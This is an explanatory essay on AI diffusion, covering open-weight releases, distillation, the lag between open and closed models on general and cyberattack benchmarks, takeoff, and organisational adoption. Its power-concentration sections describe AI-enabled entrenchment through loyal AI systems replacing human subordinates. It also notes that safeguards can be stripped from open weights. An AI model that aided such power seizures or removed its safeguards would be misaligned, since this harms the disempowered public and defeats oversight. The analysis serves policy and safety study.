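# How the spread of AI affects power concentration and resilience to misuse

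## What spreads, what counts as concentrated power, and what resilience means

AI diffusion is the spread of AI capabilities, and of goods that AI makes possible or much cheaper, from those who first have them to everyone else. A few companies train the most capable AI systems, which researchers call the frontier. Other developers, businesses, governments and the public get similar capabilities after a lag that varies by group.

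People who study AI's long-run effects disagree about whether it should spread widely and quickly. Giving many people powerful AI makes citizens and rival firms harder to dominate, but it also makes terrorists and criminals harder to stop.

A developer's decision to publish a model's weights can affect both power concentration and resilience to misuse. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists wider distribution of decision-making power, less concentrated markets and more outside scrutiny among the benefits of open release. The harms it lists include deepfaked sexual images of real people and AI-generated child abuse material. It adds that a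 small team with the weights can cheaply remove some of the developer's safeguards, though others are harder to undo.

### Five things that can spread

The spread of AI can mean the spread of the ability to build models, access to them, control over weights and computing power, adoption inside organisations, or AI-enabled goods. These often spread at different speeds, and they don't all shift power in the same direction.

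Building a model takes know-how, data, money and a lot of computing power. The ability to build one spreads as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A group that can train its own model can use it without anyone's permission and leave out the safeguards.

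Access is weaker because it means using a model that someone else built and runs, through a chat window or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests). The company running the model can see the requests, refuse some of them and close the account.

Control over weights and computing power removes that dependence, at least in part. Weights can spread because a developer releases them or because they leak, as Meta's Llama model did online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Chips spread much less easily. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs (2026) report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. So a student may have the full weights of a very large model but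 no machine that can run it well, let alone run ten thousand copies at once.

An organisation adopts AI when it changes how it works in order to use it. A hospital whose doctors have chatbot accounts has access to AI, but it has adopted AI only once its scheduling, records or diagnosis run on it. By then the hospital would also struggle to do without it.

AI-enabled goods include vaccines, security software, sensors, drones, robots and surveillance systems. They can reach people who have no access to AI. For example, a nurse can give an AI-designed vaccine in a village where nobody has ever used AI. The physical goods need factories, shipping and buyers, unlike a downloaded file. Who benefits also varies, since a software patch protects everyone who installs it, while a surveillance system mostly serves its operator.

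### Concentration in development, services and control

People also use "concentrated" loosely when they talk about AI. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates three dimensions that they tend to conflate.

The first is the development of cutting-edge models, which can be measured by the leading developers' share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. The second is the provision of AI services. This could be spread out even if development were concentrated, for example if a handful of developers licensed their models to hundreds of independent hosting companies. The third is control, meaning who directs AI systems and decides which tasks they perform. At one extreme, every major system obeys the US president. At the other, billions of users each give their own instructions, or billions of AI agents pursue separate aims. In October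 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was concentrating and moderately strong evidence that services were consolidating, but found that control was still spread among many users.

If a billion people use a model that one company trains, runs and can switch off, development and service are both concentrated. Control is harder to classify. Users ordinarily decide what the model does, which makes control look about as dispersed as it could be, but they lose that control if the company withdraws the model.

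A commenter on Barnett's post raised this objection. Whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and the commenter expected them to do so during a rapid advance in AI, so the first two dimensions determine the third. Barnett replied that Amazon has final control over the servers it rents out, but lets customers run more or less what they like because it depends on their money and could not use all those servers itself. Contracts and law might further constrain an AI company, as they constrain a bank that holds other people's deposits. But Barnett granted that if a company could seize all the AI systems it hosts without serious harm to its business, control was concentrated all along and observers had misjudged it.

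That concession means the number of users doesn't measure how widely control has spread. A billion accounts show that many people have access, but whether they also have some control depends on what the company would lose by closing those accounts, and on whether a court or a competitor could undo the damage. This can change even if the number of users doesn't. Amazon is restrained because it needs its customers, and a company that gained more from using its AI for its own purposes would need them less.

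Developers cannot shut off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because they cannot recall the copies. The copies still need computers to run on, though, and a cloud company can refuse to host them.

### Extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as occurring when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

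Stead and Hobbs describe several ways of acquiring such power. One country or company may have much better AI than anyone else, because it built up a lead gradually, because AI that improves AI widened the gap suddenly, or because someone hacked or seized the systems. It may have far more chips. Or it may combine ordinary access to AI with something its rivals lack, as when a government adds AI to an existing security apparatus. They also describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Wide access is therefore compatible with extreme concentration, and whether it makes concentration less likely is an empirical question.

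Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic. Epistemic disempowerment comes from control over what people can know, through censorship, manipulation or the AI systems that select their information. Entrenchment is the least familiar component. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence officers and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, as well as the population's labour, taxes and soldiers. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could replace these subordinates and that automation could end the need for the population's contributions. They also point out that a leader's death often brings change, but values built into AI systems could outlast the people who chose them.

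*Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing global problems, uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which a small number of people have the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not automatically count, because no single government makes all such decisions today. The article describes power as already very unequal, since over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But today's inequality still falls short of the definition, as no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Both definitions involve a lasting state in which one actor or a small group can override almost everyone else and nobody can effectively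 contest it.

Ordinary market dominance falls well short of extreme power concentration. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build applications. They worry that these companies will use their position against start-ups that both depend on them and compete with them, and they propose to bar unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* starts with the usual subjects of competition law, such as extractive prices, poor service and firms that favour their own products, then turns to national security and political problems. A dominant firm may do harm, but a remedy like Ramzanali and Wheeler's depends on a state that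 can enforce rules on the firm, and in extreme power concentration no such state remains. Dominance could lead to extreme concentration if the firm became rich or indispensable enough to escape the rules.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

Nonproliferation and resilience are both ways to reduce misuse. Nonproliferation means trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, however widely those capabilities have spread.

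Bernardi and colleagues make the difference precise with a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate phishing, writing deceptive emails to a company's staff. The initial harm is the break-in, and wider damage follows if the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state.

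Nonproliferation works on the first two links. A developer can decline to build the capability, train the model to refuse certain requests, or offer it only through an API and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures capability-modifying, a term that also covers measures outside nonproliferation, such as marking a model's outputs as AI-generated.

Adaptation, as they use the term, works on the other three links without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. In the phishing case, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and the state can threaten punishment, so that fewer people try (avoidance). The company can train its staff to spot suspicious emails and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful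 theft is worth less (remedy). They use resilience to mean the capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

The word "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts that enforcing it took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was workable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The case for AI nonproliferation usually starts from the prospect that advanced coding and research abilities would make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains this reasoning but rejects its conclusion. She proposes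 instead to make good use of "adaptation buffers", the time between when we know a dangerous capability is coming and when it is widely available.

Some policies both restrict diffusion and build resilience. Under staged release, a developer makes a model available to wider and wider groups, which restricts diffusion for a while and gives everyone else time to prepare. Selective access gives a capability to chosen users, such as the people who maintain widely used software, before or instead of the public, which strengthens defenders while withholding the capability from possible attackers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), recommends other measures that are plainly about resilience: stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new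 threats.

### Takeoff

How much time society has to adapt depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, usually because AI systems do much of the AI research. Takeoff can vary independently in when it starts, how fast it goes, how capable AI becomes, and how many groups take part.

The textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that.

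The speed of AI takeoff has no agreed measure. The classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time between AI that matches humans in general and AI that far surpasses them. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both endpoints hard to pin down and prefers to look at physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On a typical "fast" view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect on the outside world, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On a "slow" view, the acceleration has to wait for robots and factories, but the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

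*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses another measure of takeoff speed, the time it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that can do all of them. It also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in their impact on the world. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean smooth, because a smooth takeoff could well be over sooner than an abrupt one.

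Height is how far capabilities rise before they level off. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, could grow before reaching physical limits. Better software could multiply it by about 10^13, better chip technology by a further 10^6, and building more chips by a further 10^5, with another factor of 10^9 if industry captured all of the sun's energy from space. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought roughly one jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone would allow about four such jumps. These are rough ceilings, and a takeoff could stop far below them.

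The speed of an AI takeoff doesn't determine how far it goes. AI research could speed up tenfold within a few months and then run out of improvements, or it could progress gradually for decades and reach an extremely high level of capability. People call both of these takeoffs "shallow", the first because it ends at a low level and the second because progress is gradual, but they have very different consequences for anyone trying to catch up or prepare.

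Richard Ngo, a researcher whom Barnett quotes, now prefers to classify AI takeoffs by the number of participants rather than by speed. His spectrum runs from a concentrated takeoff, inside one organisation in one country, to a distributed takeoff involving many organisations and countries. Barnett agrees that this matters but finds the two terms too ambiguous on their own, because a takeoff might be concentrated in who develops the models and distributed in who decides what they do.

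## How quickly AI capabilities reach other developers and the public

The number of groups that take part in a takeoff depends partly on how soon other developers can match the leader. Anyone who can pay usually gets access to a commercial model on the day it is released. Downloadable weights, which give users control of the model itself, take longer to reach the same level. By most recent measurements, the best publicly available weights perform about as well as the best commercial models from three to seven months earlier. The lag is this short because developers learn from one another in several ways, sometimes without permission.

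### How capabilities leave the frontier

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The number of calculations AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed for this task about every nine months. Over four years, these two trends together would cut the cost about 160-fold, which accounts for most of the fall in price, with algorithms contributing far more than chips.

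Running a model has become cheaper too. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in 2023 to about $0.40 in mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

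A better algorithm helps other developers only if they find out about it. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such advances now spread mostly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Even without copying any files, an engineer who moves can bring knowledge of which approaches worked and which weren't worth trying.

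Other developers can rediscover an advance quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first commercial model with the same score.

An open-weight release lets everyone else use a model without paying to train it, but a developer still has to cover that cost, and developers can change their minds about releasing weights. The analyst firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese site @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, notes that Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of its later Muse Spark. Alibaba released a small version of a recent model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the full-sized one. RedMonk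 also finds that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews towards business.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. This takes only ordinary customer access and spares the developer much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. It doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot query.

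Observers disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that distillation is widely believed to explain their rapid progress, which several of the companies deny. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier, and within a week the White House had stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* instead attributes K3 to good work on familiar factors such as data, algorithms and architecture, by a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

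American developers have since strengthened their defences against distillation, partly by hiding their models' reasoning, and the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware suggests that these changes could increase the lag to about nine months. If the lag barely grows, distillation probably mattered less than American companies believe. If it does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to reduced distillation and how much to the chip rules.

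Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the same capabilities as its developer, with no lag. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Theft by a state or a large company is more worrying than theft by a small gang, because a state or large company is more likely to have the chips to run the model.

### Why the biggest spenders can stay ahead

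Pilz and colleagues also built a simple model of what falling costs do to the distance between leaders and followers. If i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and p is the performance of the model it gets, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of calculations that a given amount of money buys, and it rises as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance that a given number of calculations produces, and it rises as algorithms improve. The combination of the two is called compute efficiency.

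When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer can reach a higher level for the same spending. Large companies can therefore reach levels that nobody has reached before, while smaller ones reach the level the large companies have just passed.

Falling training costs bring existing capabilities to more developers, but falling costs alone do not bring those developers closer to the frontier. If costs fell threefold every year, a hypothetical capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $111 million after two years and about $12 million after four, which many more organisations could afford. But a leader still spending $1 billion after four years would get 81 times as much effective computing power as it did at the start. A firm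 that could spend only $12 million would therefore be four years behind the leader, and would stay four years behind for as long as neither budget changed. A firm with a tenth of the leader's budget would stay about two years and one month behind.

In practice, the gap may widen because leaders' budgets grow. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every year while the small firm's stayed flat, the lag would grow by four to five months a year. The gap also widens when leaders keep their algorithms secret or, like Google, design their own chips.

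Followers can catch up fully if the leader runs out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget now adds little accuracy. Pilz and colleagues point out that even then, the early leader may keep its customers by building its AI into products they already use. Where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a very small advantage in performance can be worth a great deal.

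They expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order, appearing first in the biggest spenders' models and later within reach of many others. Specialised scientific models may be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous model of that kind.

The basic version of this model assumes that developers have only the capabilities they can train for themselves, but recent evidence suggests that copying matters a lot. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and in a dataset from Epoch AI it scores within two points of GPT-5 on a general index of capability. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. If efficiency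 tripled each year, a saving that large would take more than two years. So either efficiency has improved much faster than that, or Moonshot learned much from other companies' methods and models, or the two models are less alike than their test scores suggest.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model and counting the time since a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first performed as well. The public could take more or less time than this to get an open-weight model that matches today's best closed model.

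Epoch AI has published several such estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Raschka repeated the calculation in December.

| Source and date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
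| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, on one day | 3 months |

Both of Epoch AI's general estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the first, Epoch AI plotted the best scores of open and closed models over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average came to 3.5 months, but the estimate is uncertain, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 months to 5.3. The gap varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a time level with the best closed model.

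For the second estimate, Epoch AI went through the period day by day and used a lenient rule for when an open model had caught up with a closed one. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag is six months instead of four. The choice of rule therefore changes the lag by more than the reported rise from three months to four, which is well within the first estimate's margin of error.

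AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested models in simulated computer networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

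AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from fewer tests and the simulated networks have no human defenders or alarms. Similar internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. Epoch AI later found a longer lag for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, but it used a separate index of cyber skills, so the longer lag isn't good evidence that open developers have slowed down.

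Raschka measured the lag of open-weight models using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grew by one day each day after that. Any measurement on a single date depends on how recently someone released a good open model, which is a reason to prefer averages.

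The measured lag also depends on what is tested. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in cyberattack skills, close to the other cyber estimates (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*). Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

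Most of these tests probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Benchmarks also become outdated. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides recent AI history into eras, each with its own tests, and the multiple-choice questions that distinguished models in 2023 are of little use for comparing systems that work alone for hours.

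The trend in the lag is even less certain than its size. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the lags on Artificial Analysis's headline index and projected that open models would catch up on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's calculation using a related index put open models three months behind.

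### What a short lag can hide

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can use, as Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge. Leading companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the frontier is further ahead than the measurements show.

A lag in months also gives little idea of how much better the leading model is. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware compared Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's headline index, where they scored 65 and 47. On the index Raschka used, they scored 368 and 337. Kimi's score is 28% lower on the first index and 8% lower on the second, and neither percentage is much of a guide to what Claude can do that Kimi can't. If progress accelerates, a lag of the same length will mean a larger difference in capability.

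Many people who have the weights of a leading open model lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes requires 64 or more AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The widely quoted lag of about four months therefore applies to people who rent the model from a hosting company or own a small data centre. People who run a model at home, where no company can see how they use it, are further behind.

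A company with many chips can also run more copies of the same model and let each copy work for longer. The advantage of letting copies work longer has grown. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* recounts that when OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose with the computation spent on each question. Early reasoning models probably benefited from extra thinking only up to about the amount they had practised with in training, but James Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount.

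Tillman calls this compute extrapolation. Suppose 99% of the computation in training went to tasks that each used at most N. A model shows compute extrapolation if using ten or a thousand times N on a task still improves the result. Its ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and its slope is how quickly results improve above N compared with below it.

The clearest evidence comes from a small experiment in *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which compared two versions of a model. One was trained to reason in a single stretch of up to 24,000 tokens, and the other to reason in chunks, deleting most of its work after each chunk and continuing from what remained. On competition mathematics, the first version levelled off at a score of about 30% once it reached its training limit, while the second scored about 35% at 128,000 tokens and was still improving.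 For commercial models the evidence is circumstantial, because their developers don't disclose how much computation they use per task in training. Tillman dates the change to around the end of 2025 and expects it to be much stronger in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress.

If Tillman is right, two models can do equally well on a small budget and very differently on a large one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also sees some reason to think that new models improve most on earlier ones when spending is high, reaching scores that the earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. The spending need not be large to make a difference. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's allowance from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the hacking tasks it could do from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. The ranking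 of the leading models can also depend on spending. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index only at its most expensive setting, and ties with its rivals at the next setting down.

AISI's results give mixed evidence on whether open models gain less than closed ones from continued work. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. This is consistent with a smaller gain, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model couldn't sustain a long task or lacked the skill for the next step. AISI also repeated its short-task comparison with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and on its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70. The open models still matched the same closed ones as before, so the twentyfold increase in the token limit made no visible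 difference to the lag on short tasks.

Open models are also cheaper, which partly offsets the advantage of closed models. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if the model can get past the point where it usually fails, and it did worse on this network than a closed model seven months older.

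Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task has grown partly because models now do bigger jobs, which would also have cost more with human workers. Higher spending per task therefore doesn't by itself mean that a company is buying better answers to the same question.

Where extra spending does improve answers, Tillman expects companies to compete over computation for running models as well as for training them. It could make sense to spend millions of dollars on a single research problem even if the next generation of models will solve it for a tenth or a thousandth of the price. A rival with equally good weights but a small budget would have to wait for the price to fall. In AI research, that wait could put the rival further behind, because whoever gets the result first can use it to build the next model.

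## How quickly organisations adopt AI and AI-enabled goods reach people

The public can usually download a near-frontier model within months of a company first building one, but a hospital, ministry or factory often takes years to start using the same capability. Someone has to build a product for a particular job, staff have to learn to use it, managers have to reorganise the work around it, and a regulator may have to approve it. Physical goods also need factories and installers. These steps slow down both defenders against misuse and anyone trying to turn a lead in AI into economic or military power.

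### From a working model to changed work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation, and argues that something limits the speed of each stage.

Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, uses law to illustrate the early stages. Building a better language model is invention, and using it to power a legal research tool is innovation. A model that passes the bar exam may still make a poor tool, because legal work differs from exam questions and the model may make things up. During early adoption, individual lawyers try the tool, and progress depends on how quickly they learn what it does well and how much harm its mistakes could do. Adaptation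 means changing organisations, laws and norms. For example, a law firm might have to rethink how it trains junior lawyers, and a court might need rules on who is responsible for an AI's errors.

Much of the benefit of a new technology can depend on how organisations adapt to it. Factories once ran all their machines from a central steam engine, through shafts and belts. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in an interview published by Schneider and Hauser (2023), *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that electricity raised productivity only once factory owners abandoned this layout and powered each machine separately. ("GPTs" here means general-purpose technologies, not chatbots.) Some organisations go decades without making such a change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still depends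 on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising are obvious and enormous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating access to AI as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Most American doctors used AI, according to a survey by their professional association, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

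A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of choosing measures that make adoption look slow. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Work hours are the better guide to how much AI is changing the economy, but the number of users matters more for misuse, since a criminal may need a model for only one afternoon.

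Capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could remove some of these delays. They can write much of the software that turns a model into a product. If an agent can operate the programs an office already uses, the staff have less to learn and the office has less to rebuild. Agents can't change the law on medical malpractice. But work could change even if some old organisations don't reform, because new firms that relied on agents from the start could take their customers.

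Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most obstacles to adoption lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them. They say earlier software already sped up the easy parts of office work, and the remaining delays often come from regulators or other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, competition is so strong that faster work may only intensify it. They apply the same reasoning to self-improving AI, although they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers build it.

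That answer is convincing for hospitals and air traffic control, but less so for unregulated work that consists mostly of software. It is least convincing for AI companies, which decide how to use their own models and already employ people who know how.

### Technology lags in the past

New technologies have historically taken decades to reach most countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

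They estimate when a country adopted a technology from how its use grows over time, rather than from the date when the first steamship or telephone arrived. Growth is fast at first and then slows, so a country whose use is still rising steeply probably started late. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they apply this method to steam and motor ships. The pattern for the United States fits adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's fits 1868, Japan's 1901 and Nigeria's 1959.

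The draft also found that newer technologies spread faster. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. This trend began long before computers and was about as strong before 1950 as after.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The average lag is 41 years, but lags vary widely: 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. If AI spreads as quickly as 4G did, almost every country will have it very soon.

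The 4G figure is a poor guide to how fast organisations will adopt AI. Fink and colleagues count the people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. They also measure the 4G lag from its commercial launch in 2009, but they measure the lag for solar power (56 years) from a silicon solar cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and the lag for electric cars (37 years) from a 1973 prototype. Because their mobile data end in 2023, they could not have recorded a 4G lag of more than 14 years for any country.

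They also distinguish between when a technology reaches a country and how intensively the country then uses it. They estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do, after allowing for when they adopted it. The figure for the internet is about 44% even though it arrived quickly, so quick arrival doesn't guarantee intensive use.

New technologies spread slowly even within one rich country. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) tracked their spread across the United States. They collected phrases from patents, kept those that were new since 1970 and referred to technologies, and searched for them in job advertisements. INET's *How Do Tech Innovations Really Spread*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that this method yielded 1,286 technologies and 51 million advertisements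 from 2010 to 2019.

More than half of the most economically important technologies came from two places, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. Jobs related to these technologies then spread out, but slowly. A measure of their geographic concentration fell by only 18.5% in the first decade, and at that pace they would take more than 50 years to spread fully. The share of these jobs that required a college degree also fell, from about 57% in the year a technology emerged to 50% thirty years later.

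Low-skill jobs that involve using a technology account for much of this spread. Jobs in research, development and production stay for decades near where the technology was first developed. If AI follows the same pattern, most places will be able to use it long before they can build it, and the know-how will stay in a few cities. But job advertisements are an indirect measure, because a company can start using an online service without hiring anyone who knows about it. Use may therefore spread considerably faster than these estimates suggest.

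### How much American organisations use AI

By late 2026, a large share of American workers had used AI at work, but far fewer used it every day. The main sources are the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) summarises, and Gallup's survey of employees, *Artificial Intelligence*. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), also reports the business figure with more weight given to firms with more employees.

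| What the survey counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Businesses using AI, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
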